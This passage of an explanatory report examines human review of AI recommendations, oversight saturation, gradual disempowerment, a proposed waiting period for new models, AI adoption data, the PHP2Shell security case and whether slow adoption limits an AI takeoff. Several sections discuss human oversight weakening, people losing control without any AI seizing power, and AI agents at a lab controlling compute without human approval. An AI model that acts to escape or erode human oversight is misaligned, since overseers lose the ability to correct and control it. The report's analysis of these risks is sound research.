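Calculations from the two rates support the first premise, most clearly for weak reviewers. Dropping review that does more harm than good is not a loss in itself, but an organization can cause harm by dropping review if it ignores the effects of errors on others. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer is strong, and an error does 50 times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good. Review is well worth keeping, because it is worthwhile whenever that ratio is above 11. But a company that bears only a fifth of the harm from errors will count the ratio as 10 and drop review.

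The claim about competition is harder to establish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that competitors will outpace anyone who refuses to rely on AI for decisions, and that each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence. But competition is often slow to drive out inefficient firms, and the badly managed weaving firms near Mumbai survived for years. Human approval also persists in AI systems that act for themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

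Organizations can also keep requiring human approval after it has stopped working as a check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *oversight saturation*, in which AI systems produce more than people can examine. A reviewer who needs two minutes per recommendation can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the AI produces 2,400 a day, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each. The reviewer still signs them, and the organization may not notice the problem until an error gets through.

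### Ways to keep approval affordable

An organization doesn't have to review every AI decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as *in the loop* if they approve each decision, *on the loop* if they monitor and step in when something looks wrong, and *over the loop* if they set goals and check overall results. It recommends choosing among these based on what is at stake.

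Even a weak reviewer can do more good than harm by reviewing only high-stakes recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 40% of the correct ones. Each correct recommendation provides one unit of benefit if adopted. Five of the errors are among 100 high-stakes recommendations, where each does 100 units of harm. The other five are among 900 routine ones, where each does two units of harm. Reviewing all 1,000 prevents 306 units of harm but loses 396 units of benefit. Reviewing only the high-stakes ones prevents 300 units of harm and loses 38 units of benefit.

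Review by risk depends on knowing which cases are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own but needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. Reviewers also have to judge the cases they receive well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI passed 122 cases it was unsure of to people, and its own answers to 76 of them were wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

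Auditing a random sample afterwards takes less work than approving every recommendation beforehand, and it suits errors that are common and reversible. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a careful audit of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 10,000 is catastrophic, the same audit has a 3% chance of finding one, and it would come too late to help the people affected. Approval beforehand is therefore better for rare, irreversible errors.

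An organization can also measure its reviewers by planting known errors in an AI's output and checking whether the reviewers catch them, a method described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If a reviewer accepts 20 of 50 planted errors, *w* is about 40%. To estimate *a*, someone has to re-examine a sample of the rejected recommendations, since many of the rejections may be justified. Such tests would fill a gap in the evidence. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks.

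Liability gives companies a reason to consider harm they would otherwise ignore. If a company had to pay for all the harm its errors cause, it would keep human review wherever it was worthwhile. But victims cannot always trace harm to an AI's recommendation, and a small company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A company may also keep a human reviewer mainly as someone to blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites M. C. Elish's paper on "moral crumple zones", her term for people who take the blame for the failures of a system they barely control.

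A law can require human oversight from every competitor at once. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Once this requirement applies, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require anyone to approve each output, except in some cases of biometric identification, which two people must confirm. It also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company might therefore provide a trained overseer and a stop button and still have a reviewer who accepts nearly everything. Regulators could ask companies for test results showing how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

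### Gradual disempowerment

The ratio of harm from errors to benefits doesn't account for what happens if people stop making decisions in most institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilization without any AI seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers who might leave. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure on institutions to serve them weakens. People's overall influence can decline even if each replacement makes sense on its own and every AI does what its owner wants.

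If this is right, approval has a value that no single organization takes into account. But approval protects people's influence only if those who give it have real power to refuse and use that power well. Someone who signs 2,400 recommendations a day already has little influence. People can also keep control in other ways, such as voting, owning companies and setting the goals that AI systems pursue, although Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken some of these too. Their argument is about a long process that has barely begun, so the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that process.

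### A waiting period for new models

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law that would impose a safety delay on companies that build the most advanced AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company with a model that has significantly greater abilities than earlier ones would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. The delay is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

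A delay holds back good and bad models alike. It becomes a safeguard if somebody uses the time to find faults and can act on them. Amodei's outline therefore also includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training or deployment. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

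Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. This fits the argument about competition, because a company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors, while a law would make those in the same country wait too.

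The wait might also delay progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Using a model from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

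Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait and an international agreement, because he expects making very advanced AI safe to take many years. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build such AI first during a long halt. They disagree partly about how much a delay of a few months can improve safety, which depends on whether evaluators can recognize a dangerous model when they have time to examine it.

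## How fast AI spreads, and who adopts it first

Survey estimates of AI use in the United States over the past year range from 6% to 78% because the surveys measure different things. Most people have started using AI, but far fewer use it every day, and it assists only a small share of work.

### What the surveys count

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Adoption Monitor, which compiles surveys of AI use, shows that 62% of Americans used generative AI in their work or personal lives in May 2026. Such figures count even light use. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* describes a survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that asks people with jobs whether they use generative AI at work and whether they use it elsewhere. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe is counted the same as a programmer who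 works with one all day.

Nearly 90% of surveyed generative AI users said they use it every week, but only about a quarter said they use it every day. If 62% of Americans are users, about 55% of Americans use it weekly and 16% use it daily.

Figures for work vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd gives a figure for the share of work tasks people do with AI's help.

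| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI at all | 62% | May 2026 |
| Individuals who use it daily | about 16% | May 2026 |
| Individuals who use it for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 5.7% | End of 2025 |
| Firms that have adopted AI (Census Bureau) | 18% | End of 2025 |
| AI adoption in a survey of senior executives | 78% | November 2025 |

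Differences in firm size may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. Suppose 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 1,000 each. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, only 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 74% of the workers. Neither number measures how much anyone uses AI, since a firm of 1,000 can count as an adopter even if only its marketing team has a chatbot.

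The surveys also differ on the trend. According to the Stanford lab, two of them show use at work still rising toward 50%, while a third, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a decline. Executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expected little further spread. On net, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. In most of the countries, firms expected to use less generative AI, though they planned to use more AI for other purposes, such as data processing and robotics.

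Adoption varies widely by age. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 36.8% of people used generative AI in 2025, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). The share was over 75% among students and 14% among people aged 55 to 75, an age group that includes many leaders of hospitals, courts and ministries.

### Faster than the personal computer?

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The personal computer had reached only about 20% three years after IBM released its first one in 1981. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reportedly also finds that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, reaching 53% of the population within three years.

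Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out what each technology cost and how much people used it. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. A family that paid that much for a computer probably used it more than someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question.

Bick and colleagues' own figures for work support this objection. They found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC in workplaces, where the employer usually pays for the computer. The workplace comparison is more useful for AI advisors, because their benefits depend on changes in how organizations work.

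### Why electric motors paid off late

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity by comparing them to factory electrification, which had been just as slow. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

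In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners built factories with several stories to keep the machines close to the shafts. At first, many factories that switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

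Owners needed new factories to get these gains, and it made little sense to tear down old ones that still worked. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

A hospital that shows an AI's advice in its existing records system, but keeps the same ward rounds, staffing and approvals, is like the factories that switched to electric motors but kept their old drive shafts.

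### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds that official statistics make this delay look worse than it is. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to redesign their processes and retrain their staff, and the statistics mostly don't count this work as investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work around a new technology instead of producing. Output drops to 90 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten were building something of value. If the redesign later allows the 100 workers to produce 110 units, measured productivity rises by 22% from its low point. The lasting gain is only 10%, and part of it is the return on an investment that the statistics left out. On a graph, measured productivity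 dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for hidden investment in computers, software and research, and estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse a useless technology, which would cause the same early dip. Researchers could tell a useful technology from a useless one by tracking whether the firms that reorganized first come to outperform similar firms that did not.

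Another, simpler explanation for AI's lack of a visible effect on the economy is that the total gain is still too small to stand out. Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development. If AI assisted 5.7% of all work and made that work 26% more productive, total output would rise by about 1.5%. A rise of that size over the three years after ChatGPT's release would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, even if every firm had already finished reorganizing.

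### Forecasts that were too slow

The history of electrification suggests that AI may spread slowly, but recent forecasts of slow AI progress have been inaccurate. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

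Some of the largest forecasting errors were about AI's abilities. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

Forecasts about adoption were also too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

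Not every forecast was too cautious. Todd's own prediction that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. But a small number of heavy users can account for much of it, and $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Sales have outpaced forecasts, but the effect on the economy has not. This pattern is consistent with reorganization being the slow step.

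### Benefits that need many people and harms that need one

Some uses of AI need several groups to cooperate, while others need only one willing person. Suppose a hospital can introduce an AI's new treatment plan only if its doctors, nurses, managers, insurers and regulators all agree. If each group has a 50% chance of agreeing within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 3%. Now suppose 1,000 people could use the same AI to commit a crime, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of trying within the year. The chance that at least one tries is over 99%.

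If AI's uses follow this pattern, its harms may arrive before many of its benefits. But the example exaggerates the difference. Groups influence one another, so once one agrees, the others are more likely to agree too. Attempts to cause harm can also fail, and many crimes require several people. Some benefits need only one user, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash and decides to see a doctor.

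Governments need more agreement than most institutions to adopt AI, and they also have to respond when others misuse it. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of the research organization Forethought argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI and should start catching up now. A government that lags too far may be unable to understand or respond to dangers created by AI, and elected officials may lose the ability to oversee companies far more capable than their own agencies. Vaintrob also warns that an agency that waits for a crisis to adopt AI will do so in a hurry.

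Vaintrob also sees risks in adopting AI too fast. An agency might deploy unsafe systems, or outsiders might exploit its AI to influence decisions that should be independent. Military and intelligence agencies that adopt AI quickly could also intensify an arms race. Vaintrob therefore favors measures that make adoption easier and safer, such as hiring technical staff and simplifying procurement. Vaintrob also favors having emergency plans and capable groups outside government that could help.

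Hiring engineers who can test an AI seems worthwhile however much AI an agency ends up using. Speeding up adoption is easier to justify for defending computer systems than for decisions about individuals, such as benefits or bail. Attackers will use AI whatever the government does, while a mistake in decisions about individuals can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

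In software security, AI can produce correct warnings faster than organizations can act on them. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a website's server without a password.

The developers had found the first sign of one flaw in 2024. If a request used up PHP's available memory at the wrong moment, the program could later treat half-finished data as valid. They drafted several fixes, but each might have broken existing software, created a new weakness or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and struggled to choose. Nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of the code were busy. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release,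 and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". The team has since started moving toward majority decisions.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A theoretical warning had failed to persuade the developers for two years, but the working attack immediately made fixing the flaw their top priority, and they released the fix 71 days later. Demonstrating a problem is one way a more capable advisor can raise the share of its advice that people accept.

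Calif used only generally available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Skilled attackers could therefore have made the same discovery, and some apparently had done so before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the release.

The developers had planned to give the fix to the largest web hosts before announcing it. On October 20, word of the flaws leaked, and cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the EU advised organizations to take systems offline. A group with suspected links to China took control of 25 servers and broke into a network affiliated with the US government, according to *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026).

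The first wave of mass break-ins that many had feared did not happen. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says this was because large hosts got the fix early and because of luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. A few companies host so many websites that persuading them to install the fix protected many sites at once. Millions of other websites and servers were still vulnerable at the end of October.

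### Too many reports for the reviewers

Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI has made security reports much easier to write and that the team receives far more of them than before. From July 1 to mid-October, the team published 15 security flaws and closed another 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe real vulnerabilities. So about one in eight of these cases led to a published flaw. The figures do not separate AI-written reports from the rest.

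The team uses AI to sort reports and test the claims in them, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every fix. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. The team resolved about eight cases a week over those 15 weeks. At that rate, if ten arrived each week, the backlog would grow by about 100 a year, even if every report were correct.

An organization that controls its own software can move much faster. When Anthropic fixed the security issues in its internal systems, as described earlier, it did not need outside developers to agree or millions of website owners to install anything.

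### Why an organization might wait to install a fix

A software fix can cause damage. On November 17, 2026, the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed, and the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed PHP fixes, which he said had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. A source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) supported his account. The NSA said the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*), and the two accounts could both be true.

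*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also linked outages to hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found. It is unclear whether the NSA hurried, however, because its network failed 27 days after the October release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) provides better evidence that speed can reduce quality. It reports that PHP's own developers had to repair an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell in November.

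An organization that tests a fix before installing it accepts a higher risk of attack in return for a lower risk of an outage. Let *h* be the chance of a successful attack on each day of waiting, *L* the loss from an attack, *d* the number of days spent testing, and *C* the cost of an outage. If testing lowers the chance of an outage from *p*₀ to *p*₁, waiting is worthwhile when

*d* × *h* × *L* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C*

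Suppose an attack would cost an organization $10 million, an outage caused by a security fix would cost $1 million, and testing the fix for five days would lower the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%. Testing saves an expected $40,000. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.05%, waiting five days costs an expected $25,000, so the organization should test first. If the daily chance is 0.1%, waiting costs an expected $50,000, so it should install the fix immediately.

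AI can push organizations to hurry by raising *h*. Google has reported that hackers use AI to study a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs, so the danger can rise just after the release. But AI could also shorten *d* by running the tests faster. An organization can reduce the risk further by installing the fix on a few less important machines first and checking that they restart before installing it on the rest.

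## Whether slow adoption slows an AI takeoff

Many website owners were slow to install the PHP fixes. Even if most organizations respond to AI at that pace, an AI takeoff won't necessarily be slow, because the word "takeoff" can mean two different things.

A *capability takeoff* is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, driven by AI doing AI research. An *economic takeoff* is a rapid rise in output or technological progress across the economy because of AI. One could happen without the other. An AI company might have systems that do ten years of research in one year while most hospitals, farms and ministries operate much as before.

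### The argument in premises

The case for a slow takeoff runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can have large effects only if many organizations run by people act on what it offers.
2. These organizations change slowly.
3. AI progress itself depends on their adoption, because developers need their money and learn from how they use AI.
4. Both takeoffs will therefore be slow.

If AI's economic effects depend on organizations that change slowly, an economic takeoff will be slow. A capability takeoff could still be fast, unless AI progress also depends on those organizations adopting AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that an economic takeoff will be slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progress also depends on adoption.

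### Cowen's case for slow growth

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, is optimistic about what AI models will be able to do. He still expects them to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, an estimate he calls "very much a guess".

One of his reasons is the *cost disease*, the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, each produces one unit, and people want equal amounts of both. AI then makes the goods workers ten times as productive. Nine workers can now make 90 units of goods, and the other 91 can provide 91 units of care, so output rises by about 82%. Another tenfold increase in goods workers' productivity raises output by only 9%, because nearly everyone already works in care.

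In Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen guesses that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up half of the US economy. He doubts they will use AI well and thinks it would take perhaps 30 years for something else to replace them.

Cowen also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast regulators approve them. He adds that in some kinds of work the weakest member of a team determines what the team achieves, and that the weakest member will soon be the human. People who cannot tell an excellent model from a very good one will gain little from using the better one.

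Patel objects that AI could staff the slow sectors too, giving every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replies that labor is only one input, and that when intelligence becomes plentiful, other inputs such as energy and legal permission limit growth more. Patel also points to China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping came to power. Cowen answers that China started from an income of about $200 per person. A poor country can grow quickly by copying methods that already work elsewhere. AI could give rich countries better methods to copy, but their organizations would still have to adopt them.

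An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make the economy about 22% larger after 40 years. That gain is large but hard to reconcile with Cowen's prediction that AI will "transform the entire world", unless much of the change is missing from output statistics. Cowen also noted in early 2025 that market prices did not point to a rapid transformation. However, forecasts made that year were mostly too low for both AI's abilities and its revenue.

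### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can run. If AI speeds up 90% of a process a hundredfold and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process runs 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speedup can't exceed 10 times. If people account for only 1% of the original time, the limit is 100 times.

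| Share of the process that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This supports Cowen's point about bottlenecks. Once the process runs 9.2 times faster, the human steps account for 92% of the remaining time. Doubling the AI's speed would then raise the overall speedup only to 9.6 times, while halving the time people take would raise it to 17 times.

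But a process with a human bottleneck can still be fast. At 9.2 times the old speed, a ten-year project takes 13 months. The formula gives a slow takeoff only if people keep a large share of the work, and it does not determine how large that share will be.

### Whether an economy works like one process

The formula fits a process in which every step has to happen. A new drug needs discovery, trials and approval, and more discovery can't replace a missing trial. But even in such a process, better work at one step can make the next more productive. Suppose regulators approve one in ten drugs that enter trials. If AI picks better candidates and regulators approve three in ten, the same number of trials yields three times as many approved drugs.

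An economy as a whole has more freedom than a single process. People can buy more of what has become cheap, or find a way to do without the slow step. Economists measure this freedom with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Let σ be the elasticity and let ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If AI takes over the tasks that account for 90% of an economy's costs and does 100 times as much of them, while the amount of human work stays the same, output grows by a factor of

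[0.9 × 100^ρ + 0.1]^(1/ρ)

When σ is exactly 1, this formula is undefined and the factor is instead 100^0.9.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 63 times | None |
| 2 | 83 times | None |

Amdahl's law gives the same result as an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between AI and human work. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce human input caps growth, and at 1 or above it does not. Cowen's argument therefore holds only if AI and human work remain poor substitutes even after organizations have had time to rearrange the work. AI is a poor substitute in a court that must have a human judge, but it may be a nearly perfect one for a customer who wants a working website and does not care who built it.

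The elasticity can also change over time. A hospital may be unable to replace a doctor's signature this year but able to after the law changes. Today's economic data are therefore a weak guide to how far AI could eventually replace human work.

### Why AI progress might need adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

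In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan argues that the pace of AI adoption limits the pace of innovation. In his view, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, and developers cannot find out where a product fails until people use it. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI could escape these limits by improving itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so a better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a highly capable driving system still has to work on real roads, and a regulator still has to license it.

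The writer Scott Alexander and colleagues, some of whom had worked with him on the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that professionals often start using AI without waiting for their institutions to decide. They also argued that AI research could speed up before most of the economy had adapted.

Narayanan and Kapoor later found that they agreed with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* more than either side had expected. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, all five agree that automating part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up only moderately. They also agree that "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best people at virtually everything people can do, but works faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They disagree about whether a company could build it mainly in the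 laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require a feedback loop with the real world. The two acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same.

Developers need feedback, but they don't need most organizations to adopt AI to get it. A few willing customers in each field might be enough. Penda Health's 16 clinics, for example, have about 400,000 visits a year, so a developer could learn a great deal about primary care from that one small network even if no other clinic in Kenya used the product.

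Some skills also need much less outside feedback than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a program within seconds, and developers can run many AI experiments on their own machines. But it may take months to find out whether an AI's advice on treating high blood pressure worked. AI could therefore become very good at mathematics, programming and parts of AI research while remaining mediocre at jobs where results come slowly.

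Whether AI would then remain mediocre at those jobs depends on how efficiently it learns. One reader of the joint essay asked whether AI will need 10,000 examples or ten to learn to book a complicated trip. If automated research produced systems that needed only ten, a short trial with one travel agency could supply the examples. If those systems still needed thousands of examples, each taking months to produce a result, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about those jobs.

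### Evidence from inside the labs

AI companies do not have most of the problems that slow adoption elsewhere. Their staff understand the models, they own or rent the computers, and they benefit directly from faster research. A capability takeoff would begin at these companies, so the claim that organizations change slowly applies least there.

Quick adoption does not guarantee quick progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

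Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that as of September, AI had written 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

Amdahl's law needs the human share of *time*, which the 88% figure does not measure. Suppose a change once took an engineer five hours and now takes three instructions of five minutes each. The change counts among the 88%, yet the engineer can handle 20 times as many changes. If the engineer instead spends four hours finding the AI's mistakes, the change still counts among the 88%, but the gain is small.

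Writing code is only part of research. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months, and that chips and data centers take years to order and build. It is also hard to check automatically whether a new AI system design is a real advance. These limits would slow a capability takeoff even if every organization adopted AI tomorrow, so a slow takeoff would not by itself show that slow adoption was the cause.

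On November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power the company uses to develop future Gemini models. In that part of the work, the agents can act without anyone having to accept their advice.

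Kavukcuoglu's remark seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true. The situation may have changed in the weeks between them. AI could also be essential to progress without speeding it up. Suppose each new improvement takes 10% more research effort than the last, and AI raises the lab's effective effort by 10% over the same period. Progress then stays steady, but it would slow without AI. The chief of a company that sells AI also has reason to describe its progress favorably.

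Evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the conclusions of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and examined the company from the inside. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). It thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

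Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which its policy defines as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the METR report as showing that the company has already passed this threshold. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

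A doubling of speed is weak support for that extrapolation. By Amdahl's law, a process can run twice as fast even if the steps that took half of its original time are no faster. The acceleration will continue if AI is steadily taking over those steps as well, but it will stop near twofold if they are experiments and decisions that AI cannot shorten. METR's failure to find a bottleneck favors continued acceleration, but a bottleneck can be hard to see until it limits the process.

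Two other METR analyses from November 2026 measure progress in the models themselves. In the first, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the trend applies mainly to software tasks. The second uses OpenAI's records of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

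By these measures, AI capabilities rose quickly in a period that began with AI assisting fewer than 6% of work tasks in the United States, so low adoption across the economy did not prevent rapid progress. The measures do not separate progress that came from AI doing research from progress that came from more computing power or better human ideas.

Slow adoption could still hold back capabilities by limiting developers' funding. Developers pay for larger data centers with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If most organizations bought little and investors lost patience, the next generation of models would come later. So far, a fairly small number of heavy users has provided enough revenue to avoid this. How long that can continue depends on how much more computing power each new model needs.

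### Recursive technology and recursive adoption

An essay about the economic takeoff by Citrini Research and Alap Shah reached Wall Street in February 2026. Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagined companies replacing office workers with AI and spending the savings on more AI. In this scenario, US unemployment reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 fell by 38%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

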